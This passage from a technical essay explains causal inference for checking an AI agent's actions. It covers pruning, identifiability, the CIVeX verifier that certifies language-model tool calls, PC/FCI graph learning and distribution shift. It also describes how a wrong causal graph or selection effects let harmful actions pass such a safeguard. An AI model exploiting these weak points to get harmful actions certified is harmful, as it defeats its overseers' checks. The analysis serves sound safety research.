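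Some actions are worse than a random mixture of other actions, but not worse than any single one. In one of Elahi and colleagues' examples, three actions give average rewards of (0, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25). Neither of the first two beats the third on both rewards, but an agent that takes the first a third of the time and the second the rest of the time does, averaging about (0.33, 0.33). An agent can't tell this from the graph, so it has to learn the rewards first. In all 50 simulated runs, their algorithm eliminated the third action, after about 13,000 trials on average. A version that compared only pairs of actions never eliminated it.

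Random mixtures also matter when a company sets a limit on one of the rewards. Elahi and colleagues' constrained algorithm maximises a weighted sum of average rewards while keeping the averages of other rewards above a minimum. If the company accepts outages on 5% of occasions, an agent that isolates the server at random 5% of the time meets the limit. But this reduces data loss only from 1% to 0.95%, and the server is healthy almost every time the agent isolates it.

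The agent may exceed even the average limit while it is still learning, because it has to isolate servers to find out how often isolation causes an outage. Elahi and colleagues prove that the expected total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so the violation per decision shrinks towards zero.

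## Requiring a known effect before acting

Pruning leaves harmful actions on the list, and an agent that learns by trial has to take some of them to learn that they are harmful. A designer can instead let the agent act only if the causal graph and the available data are enough to compute the action's effect, and the computed effect is good enough.

Data alone are not enough, as the example of restarting a failing service shows. Light and heavy load are equally common.

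| | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with a restart | 80% | 30% |
| Recovery without a restart | 90% | 40% |
| Share of incidents in which operators restart | 90% | 10% |

Restarting lowers the recovery rate by ten percentage points at either load. But nine in ten of the logged restarts took place under light load, when services usually recover anyway. In the logs, services therefore recovered in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of incidents with a restart and 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45% of those without one, so restarting seems to raise the recovery rate by 30 points.

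### When logs are enough

The remedy is to compare incidents at the same load and then average over the loads as they actually occur. With X for the action, Y for the outcome and Z for the load, the adjustment formula is

P(Y=y | do(X=x)) = Σ P(Y=y | X=x, Z=z) P(Z=z), summed over z.

The formula gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55% recovery with a restart and 65% without, a difference of ten points, which is the true loss. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, derive the formula from the fact that an intervention on X changes neither how common each load is nor how likely recovery is given the load and whether there was a restart. If operators had decided whether to restart by coin flip, the two groups would have had the same mix of loads, and the raw comparison would have been right.

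The causal graph determines which variables to adjust for. A back-door path runs from the action to the outcome but starts with an arrow pointing into the action, such as restart ← load → recovery. A set of variables satisfies the back-door criterion if it blocks every back-door path and contains no descendant of the action. A set blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path where two of the path's arrows do not meet head to head. It also blocks a path if two of the path's arrows meet head to head at a variable and the set contains neither that variable nor any of its descendants. Descendants of the action are excluded because adjusting for one, such as the error rate after the restart, would remove part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure.

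If nobody recorded the load, the logs cannot show whether restarting helps or harms recovery, however many logs there are. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl calls a quantity identifiable, given some assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data also give the same value for that quantity. The effect of restarting is not identifiable here, because two models can fit a graph in which load may affect restarts and recovery, and produce the same logs, but give different effects. In the first model, the table above is true and restarting lowers the recovery rate by ten percentage points. In the second, load has no influence on recovery, and restarting raises the recovery rate from 45% to 75%.

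Some effects remain identifiable despite a hidden confounder. The front-door criterion, which *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) extends, uses a variable that carries the action's whole effect to the outcome. An analyst estimates the action's effect on that variable, then the variable's effect on the outcome, and combines the two. More generally, Huang and Valtorta (2012) prove in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* that whenever observational data and the graph identify an effect, some sequence of do-calculus steps produces its formula. If no such sequence exists, those data and the graph cannot identify the effect (*Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, 2019). This completeness result covers only the classical identification problem. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026) shows that the rules are incomplete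 for a broader one.

Even with a usable formula, an effect can't be estimated from the logs unless they contain the right cases. For the server agent, adjusting for traffic blocks the back-door path from isolation to data loss. But the formula then requires the rate of data loss among connected servers with heavy traffic, and the logs contain no such servers because the operators always isolated them.

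### Certificates for actions

*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) uses these ideas to check the tool calls of language-model agents. The agent submits each proposed action as an "action frame", which gives the tool, the variable it sets, the new value, the utility variable that measures success, the expected cost, and whether the action is reversible. CIVeX then tests whether the action's effect on utility is identifiable from a causal graph that the designers committed to beforehand. It does not learn the graph, which is itself a hard problem.

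If the effect is identifiable, CIVeX estimates it and computes a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound, a figure that should exceed the true effect at most 5% of the time. An action that passes receives a certificate containing the graph, the assumptions, the identification argument, the estimate, the lower bound, a fingerprint of the data and a risk limit. In Rovai's worked example, an agent wants to add an index to a database table. After adjusting for the volume of queries and writes, CIVeX estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85. The action passes because the lower bound is above the threshold of zero.

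| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| EXECUTE | The effect is identifiable, its lower bound reaches the threshold, and the cost is within the risk limit |
| REJECT | The effect is identifiable but fails either test |
| EXPERIMENT | The effect is not identifiable, but the action is reversible and its cost is within the limit |
| ABSTAIN | The effect is not identifiable and the conditions for an experiment do not hold |

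CIVeX automatically passes actions that only read or compute, and immediately rejects malformed or forbidden ones. After an experiment, it runs again on the new data. A REJECT does not necessarily mean the action is harmful, because a small sample can also push the lower bound below zero. In the worked example, the "risk" is the cost entered in the action frame, so the risk limit involves no causal calculation.

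The verdict on the restart depends on the graph:

| Committed graph | Computed effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Load is a measured common cause | −10 points | REJECT |
| Load is a hidden common cause | None | EXPERIMENT or ABSTAIN |
| Load is missing | +30 points | EXECUTE |

The third graph contains no back-door path, so it wrongly implies that the raw comparison equals the effect. The lower bound is about +25 points with 1,000 logged incidents and above +29 with 100,000, so more data make the certificate for this harmful action look stronger.

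Designers who are unsure which graph is right can supply several. CIVeX then executes an action only if its effect is identifiable in all of them and the lowest bound passes. Adding either of the first two graphs to the third would therefore have prevented the restart. Rovai's experiments used a single graph throughout.

### How often a harmful action gets through

Writing θ for the true effect, Rovai proves that

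P(EXECUTE and θ < 0) ≤ 5%.

CIVeX executes an action only when the lower bound on its effect is at least zero. It can therefore execute an action whose true effect is negative only if the bound lies above the true effect, which happens at most 5% of the time. The proof assumes that the graph is correct, that the data contain cases with and without the action at every value of the adjustment variables, that the estimator and its lower bound have their stated properties, and that acting in one case does not affect the outcome in another. The last assumption is doubtful on a network, where isolating one server can overload its neighbour.

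This bound limits the probability that an action is both executed and harmful, not the share of executed actions that are harmful. Rovai says so beside the theorem, but the abstract and an appendix describe the result as a bound per execution. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 950 are very slightly harmful and 50 are clearly beneficial. About 48 of the harmful actions pass, along with all 50 beneficial ones. The bound holds, but almost half of the roughly 100 executed actions are harmful.

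That is close to the worst case. If only half of the proposals were harmful and the execution rate were still 10%, at most a quarter of the executions could be harmful. Serious mistakes are also rarer than slight ones. Under the usual normal approximation, an action whose true harm equals one standard error of the estimate passes only 0.4% of the time. But the share of harmful executions still depends on what the agent proposes, which the verifier does not control.

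Statisticians know the general problem well. In a simulation reported in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008), 95% intervals covered 95,089 of 100,000 true effects. Among the 932 effects that a selection rule picked out, they covered only 610, so about 35% were wrong. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) gives the extreme case, in which every true effect is zero and the analyst keeps only the intervals that exclude zero. All of those are wrong. (A verifier in that position would approve useless actions rather than harmful ones.)

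Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, argue that a guarantee should hold for the option selected, because that is the one people use. In their simulation of a choice among several options, 90% intervals widened to allow for the number of options contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the data had picked the wrong option. One remedy is to choose on one part of the data and evaluate on another. This would help if an agent searched the logs for a promising action and CIVeX then tested it on the same logs. It would not remove the selection CIVeX makes by executing only actions that pass its test. Neufeld and colleagues also warn that these stricter guarantees can leave almost no statistical power.

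### What the experiments measured

Rovai tested CIVeX on Causal-ToolBench, a set of simulated cases in six kinds of workflow, including service restarts and data migrations. Each case comes from an SCM with a known effect. In the 840 adversarial cases, a hidden confounder is strong enough to make harmful actions look beneficial and vice versa. In the 1,050 moderate cases, the confounder is weak or absent. A method's score rises by the size of the effect when it executes a beneficial action or refuses a harmful one. The score falls by the same amount when it executes a harmful action, and by 30% of that amount when it refuses a beneficial one. Each execution also subtracts 0.05.

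| Method | False executions, adversarial | Correct executions, adversarial | Utility, adversarial | Utility, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle that knows the true effect | 0% | 54.5% | 2.76 | 2.90 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 39.4% | 2.23 | 2.29 |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0% | 0% | 0.99 | 2.04 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 0.99 | 1.43 |
| PolicyGate, which follows the logged association | 28.3% | 6.9% | −0.27 | 2.90 |
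| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning step by step | 0% | 20.0% | 1.65 | 2.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning step by step | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.82 | 2.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-word answer | 10.2% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 1.87 |

In the 840 adversarial cases, CIVeX executed no harmful actions and 72% of the beneficial ones. Without the experiment branch, it executed nothing in these cases, so all its successes came from randomised trials. The graph's role was to show that the logs could not be trusted and a trial was necessary. The simulator provided an ideal trial, with the action assigned at random and no dropouts or delays. Under moderate confounding, the certificates alone raised utility from 1.43 to 2.04.

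When confounding was weak, CIVeX's caution made it miss many beneficial actions. On the moderate cases, it executed 29.6% of actions although 49.7% were beneficial, while PolicyGate matched the oracle. A company would need some idea of how confounded its logs are to choose between the two methods, and it cannot get that from the logs alone.

Zero errors in 1,890 cases is consistent with a true error rate of up to 0.16% if the cases are independent. But the cases came from only seven random seeds, and counting each seed as one observation raises that limit to 43%. Rovai recommends using the 43% limit when generalising beyond the benchmark.

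The language models received the same graph and a summary of the same data, with instructions to execute only if the lower bound was not negative. Under moderate confounding, Opus matched CIVeX except for false executions in 0.2% of cases. Under adversarial confounding, it made no false executions but abstained in many cases that CIVeX sent to a trial. Sonnet executed some harmful actions in both settings. The adversarial results cover five seeds instead of seven because the budget ran out, and newer models have since replaced both Opus and Sonnet. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would perform, though a fixed procedure still has the advantage of applying the lower-bound test every time.

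Two further tests used data from outside the benchmark. IHDP combines real records from a US infant health programme with simulated outcomes. Treatment was harmful in 487 of 7,470 cases, so treating everybody would have been wrong 6.5% of the time. CIVeX approved treatment in 10 of the harmful cases, or 0.13% of all cases, and correctly approved it in 93.4% of all cases. The graph listed all 25 recorded characteristics as confounders and included no hidden ones. The simulated experiment looked up each individual's true effect, which a real trial cannot reveal, so the version without experiments is the fairer guide. It wrongly approved treatment at the same rate and correctly approved it in 88.3% of all cases.

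The other test used logs from ZOZO, a Japanese online fashion shop, to judge 48 items. Rovai reports no false executions for CIVeX, while a naive reading of the logs approved 16 items, 8 of which were below average. Both methods were right about 27 of the 48 items. The naive method correctly approved 8, so it must have correctly refused 19. Adding the 8 it wrongly approved gives 27 below-average items. CIVeX approved none of these, so they account for all 27 of its correct decisions. It therefore cannot have approved any good items either, and its score is the same as that of a method that refuses everything.

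### Good on average, harmful in this case

CIVeX estimates the average effect over all the cases in its data. Suppose a trial had supplied reliable figures for isolating the server. With one data loss again counted as a thousand outages, always isolating is better than never isolating by the equivalent of nine outages per occasion. CIVeX would therefore certify isolation, although on 99% of occasions it only causes an outage.

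Asking for the effect in the present circumstances helps, because the average effect among light-traffic cases would show that isolation only does harm in them. When traffic is heavy, isolation reduces outages by about 91 on average, but it is still unnecessary in nine cases out of ten. Causal-ToolBench cannot reveal this weakness because each of its cases has its own data and one fixed effect.

In the server model we know the equations, so we can count the needless isolations. With real data, even a perfect experiment may not reveal how many cases an action makes worse. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the tightest possible limits on this number. Suppose an action raises recovery from 50% to 60%. It may have rescued 10% of cases and harmed none. But a harmed case is one that would recover without the action and fails with it. Since 40% of cases fail with the action, it could also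 have harmed 40% and rescued 50%. Both possibilities produce the same experimental results, because nobody observes the same case both with and without the action.

Recorded circumstances narrow the range of possible harm. For the restart, the overall recovery rates of 55% and 65% are compatible with harm in 10% to 45% of incidents. Using the recovery rates at each load lowers the upper limit to 30%. However, *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the average effect within a subgroup is still a comparison of two averages and cannot show whether a particular member was harmed. A company that wants to limit harm in individual cases could apply its threshold to the upper limit on the share harmed, which would permit far fewer actions.

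### Checking the graph with an experiment

All of this assumes a correct graph. Rovai tested CIVeX with one kind of incorrect graph, in which some measured confounders were reclassified as hidden and marked with a double-headed arrow between action and outcome. CIVeX still executed no harmful action, but correct executions fell from 32.4% to 17.9% of cases. Such a graph omits usable information but still shows the confounding, like the second graph in the restart example, where CIVeX requests an experiment. The test did not cover errors like the one in the third graph, where load is missing and the harmful restart passes.

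In a September follow-up, *Who Verifies the Graph?*, Rovai (2026) found that a wrong graph can yield valid certificates for harmful actions, and that randomised checks caught these cases.

The restart example shows why such checks can work. Suppose operators flip a coin in each of 200 incidents to decide whether to restart, and restart in half of them. The service should recover in about 55% of the incidents with a restart and 65% of those without one. The estimated effect is then −10 points, with a 95% interval from about −24 to +4. This interval is too wide to show that restarting is harmful, but it excludes by a large margin the +30 points computed from the graph without load. A team can therefore discover that its graph is wrong with fewer trials than it needs to measure the effect precisely.

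Passing such a check proves much less. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) treats experiments as attempts to disprove a causal graph, and a graph that survives an experiment may still be wrong about other actions. *Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies* (2023) takes the same approach to medical data, using small randomised trials to reject observational studies whose assumptions fail.

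With enough data, a simple comparison will also reject a graph because of confounding too weak to matter. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, therefore estimate how strong the hidden confounding must be. They measure strength as the factor by which the hidden variable changes the odds of the action. Operators restart in half of all incidents (odds of 1 to 1) but in nine-tenths of those under light load (odds of 9 to 1), so the strength is 9. A strength of 2.2 would be enough to make a useless restart look 30 points better than no restart. An analyst can compute the 2.2 from the logs, but not the 9. A large trial that found the ten-point loss would show that the true strength is at least 2.8. Because that exceeds 2.2, the apparent benefit would be untrustworthy.

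De Bartolomeis and colleagues assume that the trial is properly randomised, that the logs include the kinds of case found in the trial, and that cases with the same recorded features have the same average effect in both. The last assumption can fail if the network changes between the logs and the trial.

The expected harm from a trial also has to be acceptable. Testing what isolation does under heavy traffic requires leaving some servers with heavy traffic connected, and 9.2% of those have malware. In a trial of 100 such incidents with half of the servers left connected, the company should expect to lose data four or five times.

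## Learning the causal graph from data

A randomised trial can show that a causal graph is wrong, but someone still has to produce a correct one. C-MADF estimates its graph from past telemetry, usually with the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. PC needs only passively collected records, which it searches for conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of the two does not help predict the other.

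### From correlations to arrows

Take malware (M), backups (J), traffic (T) and isolation (I). Suppose for now that chance plays a part in every equation, so that traffic is sometimes heavy for no recorded reason and operators sometimes fail to react. With plenty of data, PC works like this:

1. It joins every pair of variables with an undirected line, which gives six lines.
2. It deletes the line between any two variables that are independent. Malware and backups are, so M – J goes.
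3. It tests the remaining pairs given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. Given the traffic, isolation is independent of both malware and backups, so M – I and J – I go. That leaves M – T, J – T and T – I.
4. It looks for colliders, where two arrows meet head to head. M and J are independent without any conditioning on T, which is possible only if both arrows point into T: M → T ← J.
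5. It orients other lines where only one direction is left. If the last line ran I → T, then T would be a collider between M and I, and step 4 would have found it. So the arrow is T → I.

All three arrows are right, and nobody had to run an experiment to find them.

In the version of PC that Zhang and colleagues print, step 3 wrongly stops after the first round that deletes no lines. Standard PC continues until no variable has enough neighbours left to condition on. Suppose the logs leave out backups. Malware, traffic and isolation are all correlated, so the first round deletes nothing. The algorithm then stops before it tests whether malware and isolation are independent given traffic, and the false line M – I stays. If every pair of measurements in a network were correlated, this version would return a fully connected graph.

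### Several graphs for one set of logs

The example worked well because backups supplied a collider. Without them, even standard PC ends with M – T – I and cannot orient either line. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) explains that the two chains and the fork on three variables all imply the same single independence, between the outer two given the middle one. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. In general, PC returns such a class, drawn as a graph in which some lines have no direction.

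The choice within the class matters a great deal for the server. The table uses the original model's probabilities and C-MADF's rule that the agent must measure the causes of traffic before containment.

| Graph | Probability of malware under do(I=1) | Move from alert to containment |
|---|---|---|
| M → T → I | 1% | Blocked |
| M ← T → I | 1% | Permitted |
| M ← T ← I | 9.2% | Permitted |

Two of the three graphs would let the agent isolate the server without a scan, and independence tests cannot rule them out, no matter how much log data is available. Zhang and colleagues describe their output as a DAG, so someone has to choose one graph from the equivalence class. Their design lets experts require or forbid particular arrows, for example because a process must start before it can send traffic.

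### Four assumptions and their failures

Averin and colleagues list four assumptions that connect independence in the data to causes. One of them, the causal Markov condition, requires each variable to be independent of its non-descendants once we know its parents. It can fail when a company logs only some events. Suppose the server's logs cover only periods of heavy traffic, and only malware or backups cause heavy traffic. In those logs, malware is present 1% of the time when a backup is running and 100% of the time when none is. PC would therefore connect malware and backups, even though they are causally unrelated.

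Causal sufficiency means that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. Suppose malware raises both network traffic and processor load, but nobody records malware. The PC algorithm then draws a line between traffic and load, and an agent might throttle traffic to reduce the load, which would not work.

The FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference) drops this assumption. It starts much as PC does but returns a partial ancestral graph, whose lines can end in an arrowhead, a tail or a circle. A circle means that the data do not determine whether that end should be an arrowhead or a tail. From the four variables of the first example, FCI would return M ∘→ T ←∘ J and T → I. The arrowheads at T mean that traffic causes neither malware nor backups. The circle at M leaves open whether malware causes the traffic or the two share a hidden cause. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery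 with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) notes that FCI applies more widely than PC but may provide less information where PC is valid. Zhang and colleagues recommend FCI when hidden causes are possible, but the algorithm that builds their transition graph needs a definite list of each variable's parents, which a graph with circles does not provide.

Faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition, requires every independence in the data to come from the structure of the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose a stricter traffic filter adds 0.6 units of delay because it inspects more packets. It also drops two more units of junk traffic, and each unit dropped reduces delay by 0.3, so the total effect is 0.6 + 2 × (−0.3) = 0. Filtering and delay are then uncorrelated, so PC deletes the real arrow from filtering to delay in its first round. This leaves junk dropped in the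 middle of a chain whose ends look independent, so PC marks it as a collider and wrongly draws an arrow from delay to junk dropped. An agent using this graph would expect a stricter filter never to slow the network, but the filter would slow it whenever there was no junk to drop.

*Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a cautious variant of PC that tries every available separating set and marks a direction as ambiguous when the results conflict. This helps in some larger graphs, but in a triangle like this one the results do not conflict, so the error cannot be detected from the data.

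The server's original logs violate faithfulness even more severely. Operators isolated the server exactly when traffic was heavy, and every isolation caused an outage, so T, I and O are always equal. Traffic cannot vary once I is fixed, so it is independent of malware given I, and PC deletes M – T. Data loss never occurred, so X is always 0 and PC deletes both arrows into it. If PC takes the variables in the order of the original table, the only one of the six true arrows to survive is the one between isolation and outage, and it loses its direction. C-MADF's construction algorithm would then find no missing evidence at any stage and permit all six forward moves, including the jump from alert to containment.

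The last assumption is that the statistical tests give the right answers. PC keeps a line only if a test detects dependence, so a lack of data looks the same as a lack of causation. Suppose 200 records include 22 with heavy traffic and 2 with malware, both among the 22. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.012 for the link. Zhang and colleagues suggest a significance level between 0.01 and 0.05. At 0.05 PC keeps the line between malware and traffic, and at 0.01 it deletes it. (They also describe the two kinds of error the wrong way round. As Averin and colleagues explain, a Type I error adds a false line and a Type II error removes a true one.)

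PC also assumes that the graph has no loops, but networks often contain feedback. For example, isolating a server reduces its traffic, which leads operators to reconnect it, and the traffic rises again. A DAG can represent this only with a separate copy of each variable for each time step, as in Hammar and colleagues' model of CAGE-2. Over ten time steps, six variables become 60, and the number of pairs to test rises from 15 to 1,770. If the logs hold only hourly averages and the loop takes a minute, adding these copies cannot recover the order of events.

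### How much data is enough

Even if exact cancellation is unlikely, near-cancellation is a practical problem. If the direct effect of the filter were 0.65 instead of 0.6, the total effect would be 0.05. With unit variance in the filter setting and in the noise of the other two variables, PC would need about 1,700 records for a 50% chance of detecting the correlation at the 5% significance level. With a direct effect of 0.61, it would need about 42,000.

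Jahn and colleagues point out that PC's guarantees for finite samples depend on strong faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects neither cancel exactly nor nearly cancel. Uhler, Raskutti, Bühlmann and Yu showed in 2013 that a large share of possible models violates this assumption.

Robins, Scheines, Spirtes and Wasserman had proved a more general result in 2003. Where hidden common causes are possible, discovery methods can be consistent for each faithful model, meaning that they eventually reach the right answer as data accumulate. But no method is uniformly consistent, so no sample size fixed in advance keeps the chance of a serious error low across all those models. For any number of records, there are two models that imply different causal effects but are nearly impossible to distinguish with that much data. A team can therefore know that its method will eventually reach the right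 answer without knowing whether its own logs contain enough data.

Unlimited data would not remove the need for assumptions either. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard, 2022) proves the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every SCM (all but a set of measure zero), there is another that produces exactly the same observational data but gives a different answer to some question about interventions. The two models of the failing service, one in which restarting helps and one in which it harms, were such a pair. PC found the arrows among the four variables by assuming faithfulness and no hidden causes, and the theorem shows that some assumptions of this kind are almost always necessary.

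### Working with a partial graph

Causal discovery can use background knowledge and experiments as well as logs. If the malware was on the server before the traffic rose, the traffic did not cause it, so M → T → I is the only one of the three equivalent graphs that remains. Isolating the server at random in a trial would rule out M ← T ← I, in which isolation changes traffic, but would not distinguish between the other two. Experts can also supply rough structure, such as how groups of variables are related. In the simulations of *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025), PC recovered arrows considerably better and needed fewer tests when it was given this structure in advance.

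Some effects of an action can be ruled out without resolving the remaining uncertainty. In the graph that FCI returned, the line T → I has an arrowhead at I, and no other line touches I. Isolation therefore cannot affect traffic, malware or backups in any graph the result represents, whether or not hidden causes exist. In general, an action's effect on a variable can be ruled out if no path from the action to the variable could be directed under any reading of the circles.

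Park and Lee extend the pruning of useless actions to this setting. When the agent knows only a partial ancestral graph, their search keeps every set of variables that could be the best to set in at least one of the causal graphs that graph represents. The list of actions to try is longer than it would be if the agent knew the true graph, but it still contains a best action if the true graph is among those represented.

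A limit meant for safety needs the opposite rule: it should permit an action only if every graph in the class would permit it, much as CIVeX executes an action only if the effect passes in all the graphs it receives. This rule blocks the jump from alert to containment in the example of the three equivalent graphs, because malware causes traffic in one of them. It can also block so much that the agent can do nothing without a person, especially when the class is large. C-MADF's early stop could produce a fully connected graph on ten variables, whose class contains more than 3.6 million graphs.

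### How accurate learned graphs are

In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) ran the PC algorithm on telemetry from PetShop, a web shop built from dozens of small services. Each variable is the average response time of one service. The true graph is known because delays pass from a service to the services that call it. The breakdown below is calculated from the counts they report.

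| PetShop data | True arrows | Right direction | No direction | Reversed | Missed | False lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High traffic | 42 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 20 | 14 |
| Low traffic | 43 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 26 | 12 |
| Varying over time | 43 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 25 | 29 |

PC found between 19% and 29% of the arrows with the right direction. About a sixth of the measurements were missing and were replaced with averages, which may have reduced PC's accuracy, but such gaps are common in real telemetry. On data simulated from a hospital monitoring network, PC found 42 of 46 connections and added one false one. Good results in simulation are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will work on a live network. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) gives a similar warning about methods that use causal graphs to trace failures.

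Newer methods still make many errors. Blöbaum and colleagues trained FoundCause, a neural network, on synthetic causal models. They score methods with F1, which combines the share of reported arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, and equals 1 for a perfect graph. Over 14 test sets, FoundCause averaged 0.53, FCI 0.46 and PC 0.45. PC beat FoundCause on the high-traffic PetShop data (0.43 to 0.32) and the low-traffic PetShop data (0.37 to 0.19). FCI and FoundCause did much worse at detecting hidden causes. When the experimenters hid 15% of the variables in each test set, the average F1 for spotting pairs with a hidden common cause was 0.06 for FCI and 0.09 for FoundCause.

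Longer logs can leave most of the errors in a learned graph. In *CasualSynth* (2026), ten times as much data reduced PC's errors on a standard test graph only from 12 to 9. PC conditioned on at most four variables at a time, and some variables had more than four parents. Zhang and colleagues set this limit at two to four.

The C-MADF paper does not report how accurate its causal graph is. Its analysis assumes a bounded rate of wrong arrows, and the PetShop results suggest that the bound could be large.

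### Which errors matter

An arrow in a causal graph only allows for an effect, which may be zero. As Park and Lee point out, the real assumptions are the missing arrows. Adding unnecessary arrows therefore tends to make a limit wasteful, while omitting necessary ones makes it unsafe.

| Use of the causal graph | Extra arrow | Missing arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring evidence before a move (C-MADF) | Demands needless evidence and can block a needed action | Permits an action without relevant evidence |
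| Pruning useless actions | Keeps useless actions | Can discard the best action |
| Checking for side effects | Raises a false warning | Hides a harm |
| Estimating an effect (CIVeX) | Can leave a computable effect uncertified | Can certify a harmful action |

A reversed arrow does both kinds of damage, since it adds one arrow and removes another.

Errors have the opposite effects in C-MADF's transition graph, where an extra arrow permits too much and a missing one forbids a move the agent may need. The construction algorithm turns one kind of error into the other. When PC misses the causes of traffic, the transition graph gains the arrow from alert to containment. When PC adds a false cause that no stage measures, the transition graph loses the arrow from evidence to containment, as in the example of the nightly update.

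Most work on error control concentrates on extra arrows, because a false causal claim is a worse mistake in science than a missed one. Jahn and colleagues prove that the expected share of false discoveries in their algorithm's output is at most (Δ + 1)α + p, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any variable has, α is the significance level, and p is the probability that a preliminary step misses a needed connection. If Δ is 4 and both α and p are 1%, the limit is 6%. The proof assumes linear effects, Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes, but only a very weak form of faithfulness. It does not limit the number of missing arrows, so even an empty graph would satisfy it. A designer who wants to rule out side effects needs a limit on missing arrows, which is harder to obtain because of near-cancellation.

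## Distribution shift

Even a correct causal graph describes the network that produced the logs, and networks change over time. Zhang and colleagues write that causal models make security analysis more robust to distributional shift. The usual argument is that the parts of a causal model can change separately. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an agent's environment as a collection of autonomous mechanisms. If the mechanism that produces an outcome stays the same, the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way, even if other mechanisms change.

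The argument is sound, but it applies only to the mechanisms that stay the same. Whether a guarantee the agent relies on still holds after a shift depends on the guarantee and on what has changed.

| Change | Example for the server | Does the pruned list still contain a best action? | Does the estimated effect of isolation still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background frequencies | Backups run on 60% of occasions, not 10% | Yes | On average, but not under heavy traffic |
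| One mechanism | New malware copies data too slowly to make traffic heavy | Yes | On average, but not under heavy traffic |
| A new cause or path | New malware sends data out through the server's own web service | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Conditions outside the data | A standby server fails for the first time | Yes, if the graph was right | No |

The mask invariant holds in all four cases because it involves neither causes nor probabilities. The agent still gathers evidence before isolating the server, but that evidence may mean something different.

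More frequent backups change no equation, and isolation still cuts the average probability of data loss from 1% to zero. But heavy traffic is now much weaker evidence of malware: the probability of malware given heavy traffic falls from 9.2% to 1.7%. A positive result from the imperfect scan described earlier used to raise that probability to 65%, and now raises it to only 23%. The rule "isolate when traffic is heavy, unless a backup is running" was the only one of the four that met both of the company's safety limits, but it now loses data on 0.6% of occasions, above the limit of 0.5%. If malware became more common, the average effect of isolation would change too.

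Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed rule's false-positive rate cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of benign data. For the backups, that distance is 0.5, and the operators' old rule reaches this limit, with needless isolations rising from 10% to 60% of benign cases. The theorem requires no causal model, but a team must know the distance to use it, and the distance is hard to estimate when each case includes many measurements.

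The slow malware changes one mechanism, from T = M or J to T = J. Under the operators' rule, data loss rises from zero to 0.9%, because malware no longer triggers isolation unless a backup is running. The pruning result still holds, since the graph's only error is one extra arrow. The average effect of isolation does not change either, because the equation for data loss is the same. It would change if the malware copied data over a second connection that isolation leaves open, because the equation would then be X = M and isolation would not prevent any data loss.

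A causal model has an advantage under distribution shift. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) notes that the correct causal structure may help a model adapt one module at a time. For example, a team that knows only the traffic equation has changed can re-estimate that equation and keep the others.

A new causal path is worse because it can make a rejected action useful. Pruning removed taking the service down from the agent's options for protecting data because the graph had no arrow from outage to data loss. If malware later starts sending data through that service, taking it down would work, but the agent can no longer choose it. A new cause can also bias an estimate. If the company installs a tool that blocks some data theft and also prompts operators to isolate servers, the tool is a confounder that the old adjustment omits. *Out-of-Variable Generalization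 for Discriminative Models* shows that, under certain causal and functional assumptions, a model's errors in the old environment contain information about causes that nobody measured there, but this cannot help with a cause that did not yet exist.

In the last case, a standby server has kept users connected during every isolation so far. An outage occurs only if the server is isolated and the standby is off, but the standby has never been off, so the logs contain no outages caused by isolation. Then the standby fails, and the agent's next isolation cuts off every user, although neither the graph nor any equation has changed. In the backup case, the team could reweight its old records because they included occasions with and without a backup. Reweighting can't help here because the team has no records with the standby off.

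### Carrying an effect to another network

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed the theory of transportability to work out when an analyst can apply an effect measured in one setting to another. The analyst draws a selection diagram, which is the causal graph with markers showing where the settings may differ. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) uses a single square node, S, with an arrow to each variable whose equation or background distribution may differ. If the analyst draws no arrow from S to a variable, they are claiming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both settings.

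Suppose a trial at a company's head office finds that isolating an infected machine cuts the probability of data loss by 40 percentage points on workstations and by 5 on servers. The company wants to use the result at a branch that differs only in its mix of machines. If H is the type of machine, the diagram has the arrows S → H, H → X and I → X.

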